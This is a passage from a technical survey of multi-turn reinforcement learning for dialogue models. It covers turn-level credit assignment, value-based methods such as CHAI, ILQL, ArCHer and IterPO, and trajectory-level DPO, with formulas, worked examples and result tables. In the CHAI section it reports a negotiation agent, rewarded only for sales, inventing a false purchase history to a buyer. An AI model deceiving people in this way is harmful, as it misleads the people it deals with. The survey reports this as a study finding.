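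The researchers then used PPO to train Llama 2 on replies to histories from the recorded conversations. The reward came from ratings of whole conversations, but this stage was still single-turn training because nobody continued the conversations from the new replies. In the evaluation, 300 crowd workers read the replies and marked which models met each of eight criteria. Workers said they would want to use the GELI model again in 42% of cases, compared with 28% for the untrained Llama 2 and 11% for a model trained on the split rating without facial expressions. The real participant's reply got 17%, which suggests that the workers were partly judging how well the text read, since transcribed speech is full of hesitations and half-sentences. The comparison is also based on a single training run.

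*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward* (2025) replaces the least-squares split with a prompt that gives OpenAI's o3-mini the whole conversation and its rating, and asks it to divide the rating among one speaker's messages so that the parts add up to the total. A small reward model learns to predict these parts from text. In one version, the prompt also includes descriptions of the listener's pitch, gaze, nods and facial expressions. When a speaker asked whether the listener had finished college, this version gave the question negative credit, probably because of the listener's reaction. The text-only version gave it neutral or slightly positive credit.

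The new method's turn scores matched the ratings far more closely than GELI's, with a squared error of 24 compared with 177. But o3-mini knew the rating when it split it, and a correct total doesn't show that the right turns got the credit. Crowd workers judged the new models and GELI to be close. On wanting to use the model again, GELI scored 23%, the version with nonverbal cues 21%, the text-only version 20% and the untrained Llama 2 16%. The new method's main advantage is that nobody has to design a rule for interpreting facial expressions, but small changes in the prompt can change the credits significantly.

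### Simulating what follows each reply

A different approach is to try a reply and see where it leads. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score a reply by the expected quality of the conversation that follows it. For a user with goal $g$, the score is

$$\text{MR}(y_t\mid s_t,g)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[R^*(\tau\mid g)\mid s_t,y_t\big],$$

$$R^*(\tau\mid g)=R_{\text{task}}(\tau,g)+R_{\text{judge}}(\tau)-\min\big(\lambda N(\tau),1\big).$$

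$R_{\text{task}}$ measures success at the task, $R_{\text{judge}}$ is an LLM judge's score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement, and $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write. The score is a Q-function estimated by simulation, so it needs no critic. To limit computation, the simulation runs for at most two more turns, and the score is averaged over three simulated continuations.

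Averaging matters even with so few samples. In the football example at $p=0.6$, the guess scores higher 60% of the time when each reply is continued only once. This would mislead a method that ignores the size of the gap, which REFUEL does not. With three continuations of each, the guess has the higher average 22% of the time, the question has it 35% of the time, and they tie the other 43%. The comparison now correctly favors the question, but only weakly.

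To build the training data, GPT-4o wrote several candidate replies at each turn and GPT-4o-mini played the user. The highest-scoring reply stayed in the conversation, and the ranking provided pairs for DPO. This produced 500 conversations of about five turns for each of three tasks. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them, then continued training with the model taking part in the simulations. The table shows results with simulated users.

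| | Document editing (BLEU) | Code (% passing tests) | Maths (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Same model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| CollabLLM with PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| CollabLLM with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

The paper's headline figure of 18.5% better task performance is an average of relative gains over the prompted model. The gains are small in absolute terms. In maths, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, which is eight more correct answers out of 200. An LLM judge's score for interactivity in document editing doubled from 46 to 92, but the training reward included the same kind of score.

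The most relevant result is an ablation on document editing, in which simulating one, two or three turns ahead generally gave better results than applying the same reward to the reply alone. In one of the paper's coding examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want, and the other asks about the user's preferences. Based on the replies alone, a helpfulness judge rates the code higher, and a correctness test gives both replies zero because one is wrong and the other contains no code. Simulating the next two turns gives the question a much higher score, because the user's answer leads to correct code.

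The trained model also asked more questions on a task it had not practised. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions about a passage, up from 16% before training. But it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

In a user study, 201 crowd workers each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement over at least eight exchanges with the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original model. They scored the final document 9 or 10 in 57% of cases, compared with 39% for the original model. Ratings of the original model declined in later turns, while CollabLLM's rose. Some users complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

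This is good evidence that the training method as a whole helped real users with writing, but it can't show that looking ahead was responsible, because the study did not include a model fine-tuned on rewards for single replies.

### Scoring the simulated user's state

If the simulation tracks how the user is doing, each reply can get a score without any extra conversation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, do this for emotional support. After each reply, a judge model updates three numbers that represent the simulated user's unmet needs for understanding, comfort and practical initiative. The reply's reward is the reduction in their distance from zero:

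$$r_t=\phi_{t-1}-\phi_t,\qquad \phi_t=\sqrt{a_t^2+b_t^2+c_t^2}.$$

If a reply reduces the needs from (6, 8, 0) to (3, 4, 0), the distance falls from 10 to 5 and the reply's reward is 5. The distance itself would be a poor reward because it depends mostly on earlier turns, so a mediocre reply to a nearly satisfied user would score better than an excellent reply to a distressed one.

MICA normalizes two kinds of credit and gives them equal weight. The first is the discounted reward-to-go, compared across four conversations at the same turn number. The second is the immediate reward, compared across every turn of all four conversations. The reward-to-go includes a reply's delayed effects, but it is noisy because the four conversations have already diverged. Suppose two conversations both end at distance 2, but before turn 5 one was at 10 and the other at 4. Ignoring the discount, the fifth reply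 gets 8 in the first conversation and 2 in the second, partly because the second assistant had done better earlier. Immediate rewards don't have this problem, but they leave out delayed effects, so the mixture is less noisy than the reward-to-go alone but somewhat biased.

The main comparison isolates the effect of credit assignment fairly well, because the GRPO baseline used the same turn rewards, summed into one total, with the same simulated user and the same number of conversations. The table gives scores on EMPA, an emotional-support benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the user and judges the result.

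| Model | Before training | GRPO on the total | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

Much of the improvement comes from using any turn-level credit. For Qwen2.5-7B, training with immediate rewards alone gave a score of 50.8, and reward-to-go alone gave 54.5. Changing the judge model used in training changed the EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points. However, EMPA has only 30 test cases, and no people talked to the trained models or judged their replies.

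Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, get turn-level credit from the simulator itself. After each reply, the language model playing the user updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for their relationship with the assistant. A turn's process reward $r_t$ is the average improvement in the two, divided by 100. The conversation's outcome depends only on the final state. GRPO turns it into an advantage $A^{\text{conv}}$, and each turn then gets

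$$A_t=A^{\text{conv}}+\alpha\,(r_t-\bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average process reward in that conversation and $\alpha=15$. Suppose a conversation with $A^{\text{conv}}=1$ has process rewards of 0.06, −0.02 and 0.02. Their average is 0.02, so the turns get 1.6, 0.4 and 1.0. Subtracting the average ensures that these adjustments only move credit between turns and don't change how the conversation ranks against others.

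Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4, where 0 means the user ended as they began and 100 means they reached the scenario's target state. The score reached −4.9 when training left out the process rewards and +10.0 when it didn't subtract the average. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro playing the user instead of the Qwen3-Max simulator used in training, the trained model scored +16.6, so part of the gain was specific to the training simulator.

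Zhu and colleagues also collected more than 4,000 human comparisons, in which people talked to two models in the same scenario. The resulting ranking of existing models correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's ranking. This supports using the benchmark to compare models, but the human test did not include the trained models. The two rankings also disagreed about some models. Gemini 3 Flash was eighth with the simulator and second with people, possibly because people valued the way it spoke as the user's partner.

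EIBench and MICA both credit a reply for the change in the user's state that immediately follows it. A question that slightly annoys the user but makes a later answer much better therefore gets little or negative immediate credit. EIBench's adjustment credits the improvement to the later answer, while MICA's reward-to-go partly corrects for this.

*Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), which trains sales agents, instead uses fixed rules for immediate rewards and a separate reward for the whole session. The rules cover repetition, length and tone, which are easy to check immediately but don't measure progress towards a sale.

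*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) infers turn-level credit from outcomes alone, using an implicit process reward model. Such a model is usually a copy of a language model, trained so that the ratio between its probability for a text and the original model's probability predicts the outcome. The logarithm of that ratio is a sum over tokens, so it also gives a score for each part of the text. Wang and colleagues found that scores for whole turns were more stable than scores for tokens. Adding the turn scores to PPO, GRPO or RLOO improved training over existing baselines on maths tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation. They also report that the scores agreed with human judgments of which turns mattered.

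### Credit as a change in value

Developers of agents that search the web or use software have gone furthest with the third kind of credit in the worked example. The turn-level critics of Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues supply the values it needs. PPO usually combines the changes in value, $\delta_t$, through generalized advantage estimation, which gives turn $t$ its own change plus a shrinking share of later ones:

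$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

In the worked example, $\lambda=0$ gives the three turns credits of −0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, which depend entirely on the critic. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, each equal to the final reward minus the critic's value before that turn. These credits depend less on the critic's accuracy, but they include all the luck in the rest of the conversation. Setting $\lambda=0.5$ gives about 0.13, 0.45 and 0.3.

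Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid training a critic by using a known correct answer. Before and after each search or page visit, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates how probable the correct answer is, given the transcript so far. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ steps, plus a small constant. The value and the credit for the next step are

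$$V_k=\ln\frac{d_0}{d_k},\qquad \delta_k=V_{k+1}-V_k=\ln\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

If three searches take $d$ from 4 to 2, leave it at 2, and then reduce it to 1, they receive credits of 0.69, 0 and 0.69. Since a search may help only when the agent opens a result, the full method also gives each step a share of the credit from the next few steps. Used alongside the outcome reward, the method raised Qwen3-4B's score from 7.2 to 35.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches.

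In principle, TRACE fits clarifying questions well. The user's answer would take the place of the search result, and a question would earn credit if that answer made the correct final reply more predictable. This credit resembles the value of information. But TRACE requires a correct final reply, which only conversations with a known goal have. Tao and colleagues also tested it only on search.

There is little direct evidence that these methods work as well in conversation as in tool use. Lang and colleagues used a turn-level critic to train their teaching models, but they didn't test it against equal credit for every turn. Wang and colleagues come closer by combining inferred turn credit with PPO on tutoring and other collaborative tasks. Other researchers have trained critics to estimate the value of whole utterances in dialogue. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit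 assignment, counts 21 methods for reasoning, 31 for agents or mixed settings and 4 for groups of agents, but has no separate category for conversations with people.

### Cost, bias and noise

The methods differ greatly in how much extra text they generate. For eight conversations of five turns, or 40 replies, a critic or a frozen reference model only has to read the transcripts, and MICA needs a judge's verdict on each reply. CollabLLM's look-ahead could need 240 more assistant replies and 240 simulated user messages, although many conversations end sooner. Judging also takes compute, about 30 minutes on eight GPUs per training step for the smaller MICA models.

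| Method | Main source of bias | Main source of noise | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELI and its successor | Assumes the rating is a sum of turn scores | Many splits fit the same rating | Single replies to logged conversations |
| CollabLLM | Stops after two simulated turns | Only three continuations per reply | Whole conversations and the resulting documents |
| MICA | Extra weight on immediate effects | Comparing conversations that have diverged | Nothing |
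| EIBench's training method | Credits the turn when the user's state changes | The simulator's ratings | Existing models, not the trained ones |
| Turn-level critic | The critic's mistakes | The user's or tool's next response | Nothing, in the agent studies |
| TRACE | The reference model's mistakes | The next search result | Nothing |

Whole-conversation credit avoids the biases in the table, but its noise grows with the length of the conversation. CollabLLM argues that methods like this capture only correlations, whereas simulation measures what a reply causes. This criticism is fair for learning from old logs but less convincing for conversations that the current model has just generated. The model samples each reply based only on the transcript, so nothing else about the user influences the choice, and averaging over enough conversations gives the reply's true effect. In that case, simulation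 mainly reduces the noise.

Zhang adds that methods like REFUEL, which try two replies from the same point, require the researcher to restore the whole situation. For a simulated user, that includes its hidden goal and any state it keeps, as well as the transcript.

Transcripts of human conversations may not even show whether a turn helped or hurt the outcome. Suppose a counsellor is gentle with clients who look anxious and blunt with the others, and every conversation goes well. The transcripts would be identical whether gentleness or bluntness would have worked for everyone, so no reward model trained on them could learn which style deserves more credit.

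## Can learned value functions reduce the need for live conversations?

PPO and GRPO discard their training conversations after each update, and the new ones need either real or simulated users. Real people are slow and expensive, while simulated users require compute and may not behave like people. In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) found that PPO needed at least 1,024 new conversations per gradient step to improve steadily on a guessing game. If people held those conversations at five minutes each, a single step would take about 85 hours of their time.

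A Q-function could make old conversations useful again. A log records how a user responded to a particular reply, and this is still valid evidence after the policy has changed. Q-learning trains a network so that its value for a logged reply matches the immediate reward plus the value of the best reply available next:

$$Q(s_t,y_t) \approx r_t + \gamma \max_{y'} Q(s_{t+1},y').$$

NJFun's designers solved the same kind of equation with a table. Each state had at most two actions to compare, and the system had tried both with callers. For a chat model, the maximum is taken over countless replies, nearly all of them untried, and it tends to pick one whose value the network overestimates. Suppose ten untried replies are all really worth 0.5, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.81. The equation carries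 this overestimate back to the previous turn, and from there to earlier ones.

Jaques and colleagues limited the overestimation of replies missing from the training data by keeping their chatbots close to a model of human text. Later methods differ mainly in how they prevent the value update from maximizing over such replies.

### Choosing among sampled replies

In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) take the maximum Q-value only over replies that a language model would plausibly write. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on human negotiations over Craigslist advertisements, with the model as the seller. For each logged turn, GPT-2 wrote five alternative replies, and the Q-function's training target used the highest-valued one. Two other versions added a penalty when the Q-function or the price offers strayed from the log, but all three versions performed about equally well.

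In use, GPT-2 samples five replies and five prices. The Q-function, a small network that takes GPT-2's internal representation of the text as input, scores all 25 combinations. The system picks one at random, with higher-scoring combinations more likely to be chosen. Training the Q-function doesn't change the language model, so the replies stay fluent, but the system can't do better than the best of its samples.

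Against five simulated buyers, the best version of CHAI closed 88.7% of deals and earned 67% of the listing price on average, counting failed negotiations as zero. GPT-2 alone closed 32.9% and earned 21%. The best earlier system, which relied on hand-designed dialogue actions, closed 80.4% and earned 66%. Sixteen people also negotiated twice with each of three systems. They rated CHAI 3.47 out of 5 for human-likeness and GPT-2 alone 2.50, but they rated the quality of the conversation rather than the deals.

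The reward depended only on the sale. In one sample conversation, CHAI told a buyer that it had bought a phone new from an Apple store and used it for a month, although the advertisement mentioned neither. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective encourages truthfulness.

### A value for every token

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, avoid sampling replies during training. Their method, ILQL, treats each token as an action and learns from the tokens in the log. For a history $h_i$ and next token $a_i$, its main loss is

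$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \big(r_i+\gamma V(h_{i+1})-Q(h_i,a_i)\big)^2 + L_\nu\big(\hat Q(h_i,a_i)-V(h_i)\big)\Big],$$

$$L_\nu(u)=\big|\nu-\mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2,$$

where $\hat Q$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q$. The squared error in the first part averages over the luck of what the user says next. The second part, called expectile regression, gives more weight to tokens that did better than $V$ than to tokens that did worse. At $\nu=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the logged choices, and as $\nu$ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best one. ILQL thus approximates the maximum without evaluating a token that nobody tried.

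In the football example, with each reply treated as a single action, suppose the logged assistants sometimes asked which game the user meant but used the answer well only one time in five. The conversations where they used it well scored 0.8, and the others where they asked scored 0.3. Asking is then worth 0.40 on average, less than the 0.76 for guessing. The estimated value of asking rises to 0.65 with $\nu=0.9$ and to 0.78 with $\nu=0.99$, and at 0.78 asking becomes the better choice. The method can therefore learn a strategy that the logged assistants rarely carried through.

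ILQL doesn't train a new policy. It trains a model $\pi_{\text{data}}$ to imitate the log, then adjusts each token's probability as it writes:

$$\pi(a\mid h)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid h)\,e^{\kappa\,(Q(h,a)-V(h))}.$$

If two tokens are equally likely and one has an advantage 0.1 higher, $\kappa=4$ changes their odds to about 60:40. Another loss term lowers the Q-values of tokens missing from the log, because the imitating model still gives absurd tokens a small probability.

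Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on a game in which the agent asks questions about a hidden picture and loses a point for every turn until a separate model can identify it. The human data were already close to optimal, so ILQL scored only slightly better than plain imitation (−5.21 against −5.25). They then subtracted two points whenever the other player answered "yes" or "no", so imitating the logged questions no longer worked well. ILQL scored −5.57 under this rule and imitation −10.85. A simpler method that learned the average outcome of the logged choices reached −5.91, so most of the gain over imitation didn't require ILQL's approximate maximum over those choices. A well-tuned CHAI performed about as well as ILQL but took more than twice as long to write replies and was more sensitive to its settings.

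### Storing values in the model's own probabilities

ILQL's value estimates come from new output layers with random starting weights. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, argue that this wastes some of what the model learned in pretraining, and that regression towards constantly moving targets is unstable in large networks. Their method stores Q-values in the model's next-token probabilities $p_\theta$ and trains them much like supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every logged token a weight of 1, while Q-SFT gives it the weight

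$$w(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\frac{p_\theta(a'\mid s')}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a'\mid s')}$$

and spreads the remaining $1-w$ evenly over the other tokens. If the log contains a token half the time and its value is 0.8, its learned probability settles near 0.4. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{data}}$ recovers the 0.8 when the method computes the weight for the previous token.

Hong and colleagues prove that, with an exact update and total rewards no greater than 1, $p_\theta$ lies between $Q^*\pi_{\text{data}}$ and $Q^*$ for every token whose value isn't negligible, so the method doesn't overestimate those tokens. But when generating text, the model multiplies $\pi_{\text{data}}$ by $e^{\kappa p_\theta}$ without first dividing $p_\theta$ by $\pi_{\text{data}}$. A token with a value of 1.0 that appears 1% of the time has a $p_\theta$ of about 0.01, while a token with a value of 0.5 that appears half the time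 has a $p_\theta$ of about 0.25. The rule boosts the common, worse token more, so it could miss a good but rare move, such as a clarifying question in a log full of direct answers.

With a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, Q-SFT scored −13.1 on Twenty Questions, compared with −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for imitation. When trained on a tenth of the data, it beat ILQL by a significant margin on larger versions of GPT-2, which supports the argument about pretraining. Twenty Questions was the only conversation task tested, and language models played both sides of the game in the training data.

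### Two thousand steps or ten

ILQL and Q-SFT both treat each token as a decision, so a conversation of ten 200-token replies has 2,000 steps rather than ten. If the reward comes at the end, token-level learning has to pass it back through 2,000 successive estimates. If each estimate adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the value of the first token is off by 2.0, while ten turn-level estimates would be off by only 0.01. With a discount of 0.99 per step, 90% of the final reward remains after ten turns, but only about two billionths remains after 2,000 tokens. A token-level method needs a discount of about 0.99995 to keep the same 90%.

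Zhou and colleagues prove that the worst-case error bound for a token-level critic is larger than for a critic that scores whole replies by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the length of the longest reply. For 200 tokens and $\gamma=0.95$, the factor is about 13, although a bound doesn't determine the actual error. On one of their tasks, ILQL took more than ten days to converge, while imitating only the best conversations took less than a day.

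Treating whole replies as actions shortens the chain but makes the maximum value much harder to compute because there are so many possible replies. CHAI therefore considers only five replies from a frozen model.

### ArCHer

ArCHer trains a critic on whole replies and a policy on tokens. The critic learns from a store $\mathcal{D}$ of all the conversations so far, including those that older versions of the policy held. Its Q-function and value function have separate losses:

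$$J_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,y,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,y)-r-\gamma\bar V(s'))^2\big],$$

$$J_V=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[(V(s)-\bar Q(s,y))^2\big].$$

The bars mark slowly updated copies. $J_V$ replaces the maximum with an average over replies that the current policy writes for old transcripts. The policy then maximizes

$$J_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[A(s,y)\sum_j\log\pi(y_j\mid s,y_{<j})\Big].$$

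This is the policy gradient of single-turn RLHF, except that the critic's advantage $A=Q-V$ replaces the reward model's score. The critic scores the new replies in $J_V$ and $J_\pi$, so no user has to answer them. Users are needed only to add conversations to the store.

The critic can still overrate replies that no user has seen, and it needs new conversations to correct those errors. Zhou and colleagues showed this by applying the policy loss to a fixed log of Twenty Questions games. The policy's score fell to −20, the lowest possible, even with ILQL's expectile loss for the critic. When they replaced the policy loss with imitation that gave more weight to logged replies with a high advantage, the policy scored −14.1, compared with −16.8 for plain imitation.

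The main experiments used live interaction with simulators for a text-based detective game, Twenty Questions with 157 or 10 possible words, Guess My City with 100 cities, and an online shop. Most experiments used GPT-2 as the policy. ArCHer matched the best alternative on the detective game and beat PPO, CHAI and imitation of the best conversations on the harder tasks. CHAI improved faster at first but often levelled off sooner, probably because its language model stayed frozen. Training on Guess My City became unstable when the replay buffer kept only the latest 48 conversations, which is direct evidence that old data helped.

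### Is it 100 times more efficient?

The abstract of the ArCHer paper reports about 100 times better sample efficiency than on-policy methods. This figure comes from one comparison on Twenty Questions, where PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to score just above −17 and ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000.

A score of −17 is a low target, since plain imitation scored −16.8 in the paper's offline experiments. The ratio therefore compares how quickly the methods made a small gain, not how quickly they became good at the game. It is also based only on the number of samples, and ArCHer uses extra compute to train its critic. ArCHer's lead over PPO on other tasks is evidence that it needs far fewer samples, but not that it needs 100 times fewer in general. Zhou and colleagues also note that their method still needs thousands of interactions, while training with live people might allow only about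 100.

### Which methods won on LMRL-Gym

In *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) compared value-based and on-policy methods on eight tasks, each with a log for offline training and a simulator for testing. Five are games: mazes, text navigation, Wordle, chess and chess endgames. The other three are conversations: Twenty Questions, Guess My City and Car Dealer, the selling task from the MTPO experiments.

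The table gives scores on six of the tasks, where 0 is the worst possible result, 50 is the log's average and 100 is the best possible. "Monte Carlo" means a Q-function trained to predict the reward that followed each token in the log, without passing estimates back from step to step.

| Task | Imitating the best logs | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position visible | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
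| Wordle | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 | 15.4 |
| Chess endgames | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Twenty Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 95.7 |
| Guess My City | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 | 92.3 |
| Car Dealer | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 53.5 |

ILQL did best where a good solution had to combine parts of different logged attempts, as in the mazes. PPO did best on chess endgames, where it could explore, and narrowly on full chess games. Monte Carlo was the best of the trained methods on all three conversation tasks. In principle it is weaker than ILQL, because it values a question by how well the logged assistants used the answer, as in the football example with the 0.40 average. Its lead suggests that errors from passing values back through so many tokens outweighed ILQL's advantage. Abdulhai and colleagues similarly suspect that this kind of learning is harder to scale to complex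 text.

GPT-4 beat every trained model on the two guessing games, possibly because the simulators learned from GPT-3.5's conversations. The trained models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers intended the benchmark for comparing algorithms and warn that the simulated speakers may behave very differently from people.

### Writing the log with a language model

Many tasks have no suitable log of conversations. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) uses a large language model to write them from a description of the task. The model first generates descriptions of a range of people, such as travellers with different interests and budgets. It then writes dialogues between each person and an agent, with the prompt specifying whether the agent succeeds or fails. Finally, it revises the dialogues so that people reveal their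 preferences gradually and end in a mood that matches the outcome.

The failures are deliberate, since offline training needs bad choices to compare with good ones. The researchers trained a smaller model on these dialogues with a Q-function, a value function and the same decoding rule as ILQL, then tested it on teaching, persuasion and finding out preferences. In a study with real users, it did significantly better than much larger models that had only a prompt. Evidence for value-based training rarely comes from conversations with people, as it does here. Still, the rewards in the data reflect a language model's predictions of what works on people, and offline training can't reveal where those predictions are wrong.

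### Learning between deployments

Companies rarely have to choose between a fixed log and continuous live training. They can release a model, record its conversations for some weeks, retrain it and release it again. Jiang and colleagues designed their method, IterPO, for this batch-online cycle:

1. The current policy $\pi$ talks to users, and the system records the outcomes.
2. A Q-function learns to predict the discounted reward that followed each reply in the log.
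3. Ordinary single-turn GRPO trains the policy, using the Q-function as its reward model.
4. The new policy goes out to users, and the cycle repeats.

The Q-function estimates how the rest of the conversation would score, so training needs no simulator. Because every log comes from the current policy, the method can use Monte Carlo returns, which also worked best for conversations in LMRL-Gym. If the new policy's replies have at least as high an average value $Q^\pi$ as the old policy's for every transcript, a standard result guarantees that whole conversations will score at least as well on average.

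The guarantee requires a Q-function that is accurate even for replies nobody has tried. If its error is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere and GRPO optimizes perfectly, the new policy could still be worse by up to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.02 allows a drop of 0.4, which is about the untrained model's score on some of the tasks. The experiments used no KL penalty, so they relied on new conversations and on keeping the best checkpoint to catch such errors. Jiang and colleagues warn that a policy that nearly always gives the same reply provides little data for learning the value of alternatives. Deliberately varying the replies would help, but the data would then no longer come from the policy under evaluation, which would bias simple Monte Carlo returns.

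They tested IterPO on six negotiation tasks with Qwen2.5-7B playing both sides. Each of the four rounds supplied only 400 conversations. The table gives average discounted reward on new scenarios.

| Task | Before training | Single-turn GRPO | ArCHer, offline version | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist sale | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
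| Camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Job interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Alliance negotiation | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

IterPO did best on five of the six tasks, though its lead over single-turn GRPO on the Craigslist sale was too small to matter. On the camping supplies task, it lost to both ArCHer and a method that learned only from whether each conversation ended in agreement. PPO barely improved on the untrained model, but it learned from the same small batches, so the result doesn't show how it would do with unlimited simulated conversations.

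The trained policies reached agreement in fewer turns, which the discount directly rewards, and their deals were also better on all six tasks when scored without the discount. In two tasks, the policies revealed their own private values less often and made more use of what the other side had said. Training needs no simulator, but a language model still played the users in every round. The starting model must also already reach some agreements, because a log containing only failures has no reward to learn from.

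### Value functions in 2026

Value-based training is still used for conversational models, but on-policy methods are now more common. Jiang and colleagues say that most multi-turn methods extend GRPO or PPO to whole trajectories. *SocialRL* (2026), for instance, uses both on newly sampled social dialogues. Value-based training is less common partly because critics can be unstable. *ProAct* (2026), which trains agents in interactive environments, attributes this instability to the small number of samples that language models can generate, and replaces the usual critic with Monte Carlo estimates.

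Critics are now used mostly as parts of larger methods, as in the turn- and token-level credit assignment of *VETTA*. ILQL's approximate maximum is still used for agents. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to whole utterances in a fixed dataset, which avoids a long chain of token-level steps. For dialogue, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several observable user behaviors instead of a single score.

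*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) introduces BACE, the recent method closest to CHAI, for shopping conversations where a request such as "What size is that jacket?" could refer to several items. A frozen 7-billion-parameter model writes one question and one answer, and a small trained critic picks between them. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question asked. With two possible jackets, guessing gives an average reward of 0, while asking a question that identifies the right jacket and then answering correctly gives 0.9.

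Khebour and Krishnaswamy report that BACE chose the optimal number of questions more consistently than GRPO or ArCHer. They trained the critic on live episodes, but a script answered truthfully from the dataset in place of real users. After each answer, BACE also received a computed list of the items still possible, which the other trained models had to work out from the conversation.

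## How is direct preference optimization extended to whole dialogues?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on stored pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a critic, much like supervised fine-tuning. This makes it one of the least compute-intensive ways to learn from judgments of whole conversations, but its derivation assumes one prompt and one reply.

For a given prompt, the policy that maximizes the single-turn objective $J_{\text{single}}$ has a known form:

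$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where the normalizing term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, and the policy can take the place of the reward model. For a preferred reply $y^w$ and a rejected reply $y^l$, the loss is

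$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\Big).$$

With $\beta=1$, doubling the preferred reply's probability and halving the other's raises the implied chance that a rater picks the preferred one from 50% to 80%.

### From replies to trajectories

To compare two finished conversations, $\tau^w$ and $\tau^l$, the loss needs the probability of each trajectory under the trained model and the reference model. The user's messages cancel in the ratio of the two, as they did in the KL penalty, which leaves a sum over the assistant's turns:

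$$\Lambda_\theta(\tau)=\log\frac{P_\theta(\tau)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Lambda_\theta(\tau^w)-\beta\Lambda_\theta(\tau^l)\big).$$

In code, this means masking the user's tokens. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, tested the masked loss on models that solve maths problems by writing Python code and reading its output. Here a Python interpreter takes the user's place. Each training pair contained a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem. Masking the interpreter's output made all four models more accurate on two test sets, by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, than DPO that treated the whole transcript as the model's own text. On the harder test set, Gemma 1.1 7B scored 46.1% before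 preference training, 48.9% with unmasked DPO and 51.2% with masking.

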